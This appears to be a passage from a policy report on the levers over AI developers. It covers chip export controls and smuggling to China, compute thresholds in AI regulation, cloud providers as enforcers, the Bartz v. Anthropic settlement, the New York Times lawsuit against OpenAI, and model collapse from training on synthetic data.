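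Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US investigators suspect of sending chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June 2025. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and an audit later that year failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

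Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He also said the company now had a technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Sastry and colleagues rated compute highly for detectability. A cluster of 50,000 chips in operation is hard to hide, but the Megaspeed case suggests that even the manufacturer can have trouble finding the same chips while they are in boxes.

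### The effect on Chinese AI

The controls seem to have kept China's share of the world's compute small. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and the share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Including smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity. One analyst added up the supply and another estimated the demand, without seeing each other's result. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, better enforcement could still greatly reduce the compute available to China.

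The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. Graylin, a former technology executive in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese lag shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report in September 2026 put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind.

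Single figures like these hide large differences between tasks. In July 2026, the US and UK governments tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A short lag also doesn't show that Chinese developers don't need American chips. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although Moonshot disputes the filings. The lag measures only how good the best model is, and a developer with little compute may train a strong model but be unable to serve it to many users or run many experiments for the next one. Nobody knows how far ahead or behind Chinese models would be without the controls, so the evidence that the controls affect compute is much better than the evidence that they affect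 models.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Graylin argues that refusing to sell chips to China only speeds up its efforts to make its own. Chinese developers have begun to adapt their models to domestic chips, and have trained some models on them. As the two industries separate, China will depend less on the United States, and Washington will have less leverage in any future negotiation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* provides some evidence for this, reporting that Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 percent.

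However, chip counts overstate the substitutes' computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each chip is weaker, together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

Many of these chips also contain foreign parts. An examination of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

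Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. One of its systems connects 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, but the first AI chip made that way isn't due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

Beijing's own behavior also weakens Graylin's argument. It held back purchases of the H20 and the H200 after Washington had allowed them, so it evidently wants a domestic industry whether or not American chips are on sale. The controls probably add to China's determination and give its chip makers a protected market. But a shortage of chips now is a serious setback to accept in return for independence after 2030, and the case against Graylin's argument is stronger than the argument itself for anyone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive.

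### Thresholds for developers at home

All these rules govern which companies abroad may have chips. They set no conditions on how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model, and they do not apply to most frontier computing. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone a little further by controlling exports of some models' weights, the adjustable values that training produces. This provision, which BIS has now removed, would have limited where a developer could send a model but would not have addressed whether the model was safe to release.

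Some laws do use compute to regulate developers' conduct. They apply to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations. For most language models, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of adjustable values × number of words or word fragments in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion adjustable values on 20 trillion word fragments would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. About 30,000 H100 chips would need a little over three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

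| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Tell the government about training plans and safety-test results | Never put to the test |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market |
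| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup>, with the strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

These laws use compute to decide who has to comply. A developer that breaks the EU's rules may face a fine or lose access to European customers, but it keeps its chips. The laws are therefore ordinary regulation of conduct and do not depend on anyone's power to withhold an input.

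The thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. However, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms allow developers to reach the same ability with less compute. Small specialized models can also be dangerous. The European Commission can change its threshold for this reason, but it has to keep pace with technical progress.

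### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies, as suppliers of compute, help regulators enforce rules on AI. Banks and airlines already do similar work. Banks have to identify their customers and act against money laundering, and airlines have to check passengers and refuse boarding to some of them. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and cut off any that broke the rules.

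The revoked executive order took a first step by telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues want to extend this to American customers whose use of compute reaches frontier levels. ChinaTalk makes a narrower case for identity checks, arguing that without them the US government cannot know how Chinese companies are using the chips they rent.

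A cloud company already knows from billing how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can probably use basic technical data to tell training from everyday use of a finished model. But without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets. For now, a cloud company could detect a large hidden training run but would have trouble detecting skipped safety tests.

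Cloud companies' ties to developers are another difficulty. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which rents computing from it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own computing, but the company would then be reporting on its own staff. Developers might also move to countries without such rules, so several governments would need to adopt the proposal together.

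Sastry and colleagues describe stronger measures, such as chips that will not run a large training job until several parties approve it. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and some of the technology still needs basic research.

### How compute does on the five questions

AI chips are very hard to replace. Chinese developers are unlikely to have an equal alternative to American-designed chips this decade. US developers can choose between designers, but a government that controlled TSMC's output could cut off supply from all of them. A government can also withhold chips selectively, since a license can name a single buyer.

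How quickly the pressure takes effect depends on whether the holder withholds new chips or cloud access. The November 2026 rule disrupted shipments within weeks, but chips that a developer already has keep working, and IFP notes that past generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. Ending a cloud contract is therefore the better way to affect a model already in training.

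A government could in principle set conditions on a developer's chip supply, since governments already attach requirements to chips through export licenses. So far, no government has made a US developer's supply depend on safety testing.

The main weakness of these controls is that the US government can lift them, as it did when it let H20 sales resume after three months. At the hearing, Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. The timing shows why a control that depends on one administration may not last, though it does not prove that the money influenced the decision. Congress can challenge the administration. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear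 voluntarily on December 17.

Using the same power on American developers would be harder politically, because many supporters of export controls want those developers to win. The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, said at the hearing that losing the AI race was "not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Warren called for an end to "unlimited development" of AI and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. Both senators want to keep the chips from China, but only Warren's position offers much support for putting conditions on using them in the United States.

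## Authors against Anthropic over pirated books

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class action settlement in history. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept all its models.

### The complaint

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson accused Anthropic of copying their books without permission to train Claude, its family of language models. Court documents showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The books came from Library Genesis (LibGen), Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) and a smaller collection called Books3, none of which had the copyright owners' permission.

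Anthropic also bought printed books, scanned them and then destroyed the paper copies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025).

### Judge Alsup's ruling

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on Anthropic's claim of fair use. He considered each way of using the books separately. ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement* summarizes his three conclusions:

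- Training language models to produce new text was fair use. Alsup called it "spectacularly" transformative, which means that it served a new purpose and did not simply replace the books.
- Scanning purchased books was fair use too, because Anthropic threw away the paper copy and ended up with one copy, as before.
- Keeping pirated copies in a central library was not fair use.

Anthropic had therefore broken the law in how it obtained some of its books, but it could keep training models on books it bought. Alsup added that buying a book later would not excuse an earlier illegal download, though it might reduce the damages. His ruling does not bind other courts, and a table by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) shows that other federal judges have taken different views of training.

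### Why Anthropic settled

US copyright law lets owners claim *statutory damages* of up to $150,000 per work without proving a financial loss. If the three authors had held the copyrights to ten of the pirated books (an invented number), they could have won at most $1.5 million, a thousandth of the eventual settlement.

On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class, which allowed the three to sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to eligible books in LibGen and PiLiMi. The class could have covered up to seven million books. Even at $750 each, the usual minimum, damages for seven million books would have been $5.25 billion. ArentFox Schiff describes the possible total as approaching hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss at trial could have bankrupted Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

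The trial was due to start on December 1, but Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the class certification first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic said the certification put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits of the case. Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action* reports that it also accused Alsup of rushing the case to trial before he retired. The two sides agreed to settle in late August, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to hear the appeal.

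Anthropic had a point about the pressure, since a company with a good defense may still settle if losing would destroy it. But Alsup had already rejected its main defense of the pirated library, so Anthropic was hardly a blameless company paying to avoid a trial. The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit could have broken up the class, and courts sometimes find that very large statutory awards violate the defendant's right to due process.

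### The size of the settlement

The final list contained 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million. A book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Owners who register too late generally cannot claim statutory damages. The table compares the settlement with what a court could have awarded for the works on the list.

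| Amount per work | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Minimum for ordinary infringement | $362 million |
| About $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not willful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was willful | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic thus paid about four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) reports that several authors objected to the payments as a "pittance". The court answered that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, and that the authors might have won nothing at trial.

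The settlement was a substantial expense for Anthropic when it signed. In early September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $13 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement equaled almost 12 percent of the amount raised, or less than four months of revenue at that rate.

A year later, $1.5 billion was a minor expense for Anthropic. It was a little over 1 percent of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz cites from the company's October 2026 securities filing, and it would pay for only about five weeks of the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

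### What the settlement requires

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The main documents are the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

**Payment.** The agreement lets Anthropic pay in four installments:

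1. $300 million shortly after preliminary approval, which came in September 2025.
2. $300 million shortly after final approval.
3. $450 million within a year of preliminary approval.
4. $450 million within two years of preliminary approval.

The last two installments fall due sooner if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion from private investors or $10 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic has now met the second condition, and Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the share sale made the final installment due within 30 days instead of in September 2027.

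Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* calculates that about $3,127 remains for each of the 440,490 claimed works after lawyers' fees and other costs. For most trade books still under contract, the author and publisher each get half. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, for the week of November 23, 2026.

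Anthropic had 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the pirated files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies, and then had to certify the destruction to the authors' lawyers. It may keep files that the law requires it to preserve, for example as evidence in another case. The agreement expressly allows it to keep its scans of printed books. The destruction clause does not mention Books3.

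The authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning and training up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything it did after that date, and over text its models produce at any time. The agreement also states that it is not a license to train on anyone's books.

One objector asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models. Others wanted it to name its sources in Claude's answers, set up a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. She also cited Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, deleting those models would have been an odd remedy for the piracy in this case. The statement does not cover Books3 or models that Anthropic used only internally.

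### Appeals and remaining lawsuits

The pending appeals are about lawyers' fees. Martínez-Olguín awarded the authors' lead lawyers $101.6 million, a little over half what they requested, and gave nothing to other firms that worked on the case. Two groups of those firms have appealed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) explains that, under the agreement, an appeal over fees alone does not delay payments to authors.

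One author who had objected to the settlement also tried to appeal, but missed the August 19 deadline. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that both sides consider the settlement in effect unless a court allows a late appeal.

The owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement in time and kept their right to sue. About 100 of these authors and publishers have filed their own cases. They and Anthropic have agreed to try mediation by June 14, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). Anthropic argues that some of their claims missed a three-year time limit (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). Even at $150,000 per work, damages for all 1,802 would total about $270 million, so these cases are unlikely to threaten the company as the class action did.

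### Did Anthropic change how it gets books?

Anthropic switched from pirated books to printed ones, but it began doing so before anyone sued it. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become wary, for legal reasons, of using pirated books. In February 2024, six months before the complaint, it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to find another way to get books.

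The general risk of a lawsuit probably influenced this decision, since authors had already sued other developers. However, Anthropic kept the pirated files after it started buying books. The case itself changed Anthropic's conduct most clearly by requiring it to destroy those files.

Alsup's ruling also made the substitute safer to use. Anyone can buy a printed book without the author's consent, and according to Alsup the buyer may then scan it and train a model on it. The author earns at most the normal royalty on one copy, and nothing if it is secondhand. An author who wants to be paid for training, or to keep a book out of it, therefore gains little when a developer stops using pirate sites.

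Scanning does have limits. It takes time and staff, and it cannot supply text that exists only online, such as much of the news.

It is harder to tell whether other developers have changed their methods, because they disclose little about their data sources. Some buy licenses. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright lawsuit* describes a deal in which a technology company, widely believed to be Microsoft, paid $5,000 per book for HarperCollins titles. But that deal dates from November 2024, so it cannot be a response to the settlement. A developer that downloaded pirated books years ago also cannot escape liability by buying books now.

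### Deterrent or affordable cost?

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sees the settlement as a deterrent. It argues in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that the case has put "a hefty price tag" on large-scale piracy. Justin Nelson, one of the authors' lead lawyers, went further and said the deal "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners" (Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic to fork over US$1.5 billion in watershed settlement with authors*).

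Nelson's claim is too strong. A settlement does not bind other courts, and Alsup's ruling does not require a developer to pay copyright owners for training on books it has bought.

The opposing view is that a rich developer can afford to pay $1.5 billion. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) reports one objector's argument that Anthropic settled for less than it would have spent on licenses. The HarperCollins license price of $5,000 per book gives this some support, since the settlement pays $3,109 per book. But a license allows future use, whereas the settlement only releases Anthropic from past claims and requires it to give up the files.

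After Alsup's ruling, it is more relevant to compare the settlement with the cost of buying and scanning the books. If that cost were $20 per book, an invented figure, all seven million books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. On these numbers, any developer that can afford to buy books would be worse off pirating them. The Authors Guild therefore seems right that the settlement will discourage piracy, even though it gives developers little reason to buy licenses.

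A new company might still take the risk, because it may reasonably expect either to fail before anyone sues it or to become rich enough to pay. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022 and made its first settlement payment in late 2025, by which time investors valued it at $183 billion.

The settlement favors rich developers in another way. The companies in most danger are those that used pirate sites in the past and have not since become wealthy. If they downloaded the same books, they could face the same damages without being able to raise $13 billion. Newcomers are in a better position because they could buy half a million books for $10 million at the assumed price.

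### How much leverage the authors had

Once Alsup had certified the class, the authors could threaten a single developer's survival, which hardly any supplier of an input can do. But they could not interrupt its work. Anthropic kept training and selling models throughout the case, and almost two years passed between the complaint and the final judgment, which is longer than a training cycle. Printed books were also a ready substitute for the pirated copies.

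The threat also ended once Anthropic paid. The authors had sued for money, and Anthropic could raise it, so no government had to override their claims.

The authors could have asked for other conditions, since a settlement can include almost any lawful term. But their lawyers had a duty to the members of the class, who were owed compensation for copied books, and could hardly have accepted a smaller payment in return for a promise to test models for safety. If Anthropic had offered such a promise on top of the money, someone would still have had to check that the company kept it, and the agreement provides only for a written certificate that the pirated files are gone.

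## The New York Times against OpenAI and the power to take a model away

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and kept all its models. The New York Times wants a harsher remedy. On December 27, 2023, it sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan and asked the court to order the destruction of every model that contained its articles. No US court had ordered an AI model destroyed under copyright law. Almost three years later the case is undecided, but other courts have ruled on several of the same questions.

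### What the Times asked for

The suit followed nine months of failed negotiations, according to Press Gazette. Two weeks before the suit, the German publisher Axel Springer had licensed its articles to OpenAI.

The Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of articles to train the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and of copying more when a chatbot looks up news for a user. It also claims that the models have "memorized" some articles, so that copies exist inside the models (Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023)). In one example from The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), a user complained of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall," an article about an avalanche, and ChatGPT supplied its opening paragraphs. In another, a user got parts of a restaurant review by asking for one sentence after another.

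The newspaper asked the court for:

- damages, which it put in the billions of dollars
- a permanent injunction, meaning an order to stop the infringement
- destruction, under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, of all language models and training sets that include its articles
- its legal costs

The size of the damages depends heavily on whether each article or each daily issue counts as a separate work. The Times says OpenAI infringed 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $4.5 billion if counted by article, but about $26 million if counted by issue, since there are only about 35,000 issues. The publishers have asked the judge to rule that they can claim for each article.

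### The case in December 2026

Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed in March 2025. A dozen similar cases from newspapers and book authors are now together in his court. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked him to decide the central questions without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 but had yet to rule on fair use. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Axios expects a decision within months and a possible trial in 2027.

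The two sides disagree about how often ChatGPT reproduces articles and whether it harms newspapers. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the company's expert found only 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' works in 20 million conversations. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to reproduce articles, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works.

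These numbers come from OpenAI's side, and the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to penalize the company for withholding evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026)). But the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates in ordinary conversations, so it seems that ChatGPT rarely recites old articles. The publishers have better arguments about the copying during training and competition from AI answers.

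### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep these conversations because they might contain evidence of copying. The order covered most ChatGPT users, but not enterprise customers. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but Stein upheld the order. The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025.

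The publishers then sought access to 120 million of the conversations. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million but later resisted handing over all of it. In January 2026 Stein ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with users' identities removed (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In March Wang also ordered it to hand over 88 million records from before it installed a filter against reciting protected text, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

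The litigation thus changed how OpenAI ran its main product long before any ruling on whether the company had broken the law. It also gave outsiders information about OpenAI that a utility or a chip supplier would not normally get. However, a judge can order such disclosure only for the lawsuit, and part of the burden fell on users who had nothing to do with the dispute and had asked OpenAI to delete their chats.

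### Two American rulings on fair use

US courts decide whether copying is fair use by considering its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative," which helps developers on the question of purpose. Judges disagree much more about the effect on the market.

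In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His reason was *market dilution*. A model trained on romance novels might produce thousands of new ones. Even if none copied any particular book, together they could take sales from the novelists whose work the model was trained on. The authors lost because they had hardly any evidence that this was happening.

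Judge Alsup had rejected the market dilution argument two days earlier in the Anthropic case, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. The comparison understates the scale of the competition, because a model can produce a book in minutes. But copyright has traditionally protected authors from copying, not from competition, so it is uncertain whether higher courts will accept the argument.

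The news publishers have tried to supply the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports their calculation that OpenAI's models could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. The publishers also point to Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. These examples show that competing articles are cheap to produce, but not that readers have left the Times for them. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and an economist hired by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites no less than before. A struggling local newspaper might be a better plaintiff for this theory.

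On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers, and its contractor had written about 25,000 practice memos to train it. Many of the memos used headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. The court held that this was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

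Madigan (2026), writing for a group of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the ruling will hurt companies like OpenAI. The facts of the case give some reason to doubt this. Ross's system found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. Ross also advertised directly against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." ChatGPT has far more uses than reading the news, and the Third Circuit's decisions do not bind a court in New York. The ruling helps the Times mainly by confirming that training is not automatically fair use when the result competes with the original.

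### Is a model a copy?

American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so their power to take a model away depends largely on whether the model contains any. Two European courts considered this question in November 2025 and reached different conclusions.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the London company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing a counterfeit. The High Court disagreed, finding that the model was not an infringing copy because it had learned from photographs but did not store them.

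A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying. German law allows copying texts to analyze them, but the court decided that this exception did not cover memorized lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics. OpenAI could still appeal.

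The two cases differ in their facts as well as their law. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures, while GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics. A sensible reading is that a model contains a copy of a work if someone can get the work back out. This reading would help the Times with the articles in its complaint, but probably not with most of the other six million articles.

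### Would a court order OpenAI to stop?

Even if the Times wins, it has no automatic right to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required the winning side to satisfy four conditions to get one. The appeals court that covers New York has since applied them to copyright too. The table sets out what each side could argue.

| Condition | For the Times | For OpenAI |
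|---|---|---|
| The owner suffers harm that nobody can repair later | Readers who get used to AI answers may never return | Subscriptions have grown |
| Money is not an adequate remedy | Lost readers and market dilution are hard to measure | The Times already sells licenses |
| The balance of hardships favors an injunction | OpenAI could train new models without the articles | Losing a model would disrupt its whole business |
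| An injunction would not harm the public | The public needs newspapers that can pay reporters | More than a billion people use the models |

The Times would find the condition about money the hardest to meet. It has licensed its articles to Amazon, so it evidently accepts payment for this kind of use. In *eBay*, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned about patent owners who use the threat of an injunction to extract excessive payments when their invention is only a small part of a product. His warning could also apply to a newspaper whose articles are only a small part of a training set.

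A court could issue a narrower order requiring OpenAI to block outputs that reproduce Times articles, stop collecting new ones, or leave them out of its next model. Removing the articles from an existing model is harder, because every document in the training data has slightly influenced the same set of parameters. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular texts, but these methods are unreliable. Since OpenAI regularly replaces its models, a judge could give it until the next one to comply. The Times would then get real control over its articles without ChatGPT being taken offline.

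### Would a court destroy a model?

Under Section 503(b), a court "may" order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of equipment for making them. The law professor João Marinotti, in an article republished by Local News Matters, compares this to a counterfeit vinyl case, in which a court can order the destruction of both the records and the master disks. ChatGPT might count as either an illegal copy or a machine for making copies.

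Marinotti nevertheless considers destruction extremely unlikely, because a court can order it only if it would not prevent lawful activities and nothing else would stop the infringement. A pirate's master disk has no lawful use, but people use ChatGPT for tasks that don't involve Times articles, such as writing code or planning a holiday. A court could also order filters or retraining, which are milder remedies.

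This argument seems right for a model in wide use. Destroying training sets is more plausible, because a finished model can run without the infringing archive. OpenAI would then need another source for the same articles to use them in its next model.

Litigation is slow, which makes destruction even less of a threat. In the book authors' part of the case, Stein removed references to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and later systems, so the claims cover models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, according to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*. An order limited to those models would mostly destroy software that OpenAI has already replaced.

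The request may still be useful in settlement talks. If OpenAI saw a 1 percent chance of losing a $50 billion business (both figures are invented), it would be worth paying up to $500 million to remove the risk. A lawsuit can also end a small company without such an order. Ross closed its service in early 2021, years before a judge ruled against it, because it could not raise money during Thomson Reuters's lawsuit.

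### Buying licenses

The obvious substitute for copying an article without permission is to pay for it. News reports have put prices on several deals:

- News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI.
- Reddit, a discussion site, licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year.
- Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

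The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. Amazon's payment covers little more than 1 percent of that annual spending, and a frontier developer could afford many such deals. Suing instead is expensive for publishers. The Times spent $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024 alone, which few other publishers could match.

Some settlements turn opponents into business partners. Warner Music dropped its suits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and agreed to launch joint platforms with them, according to Reuters. Such a partner has a financial interest in the developer's growth, so it has less reason to restrain the developer.

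If Stein rules that training is fair use, publishers will lose much of their bargaining power over training. They may keep more of it over current news, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after training and ChatGPT has to fetch recent pages from the web. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

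Fresh articles are also an input that publishers can still withhold. A site can list the programs it wants to block in a file called robots.txt, and the Times began blocking ChatGPT's browsing program in April 2024. But the block is incomplete because ChatGPT can also get excerpts from Microsoft's Bing search engine. OpenAI says that more than 96 percent of the browsing-related copies the publishers complain of were only short excerpts from Bing. To withhold those too, a publisher might have to give up visitors from Bing.

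### Training on synthetic data

Developers can also train on text that another model has written, known as synthetic data. The risk is that errors accumulate. Suppose that each generation of a model learns a bell curve from *n* examples produced by the generation before. With the standard estimate of the curve's width, the expected variance after *t* generations is

variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>

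With 100 examples per generation, 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Rare cases disappear first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in language models in *Nature* in 2024 and called it "model collapse."

But developers do not have to work this way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided collapse if synthetic text supplemented the original data rather than replacing it. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. With enough data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text.

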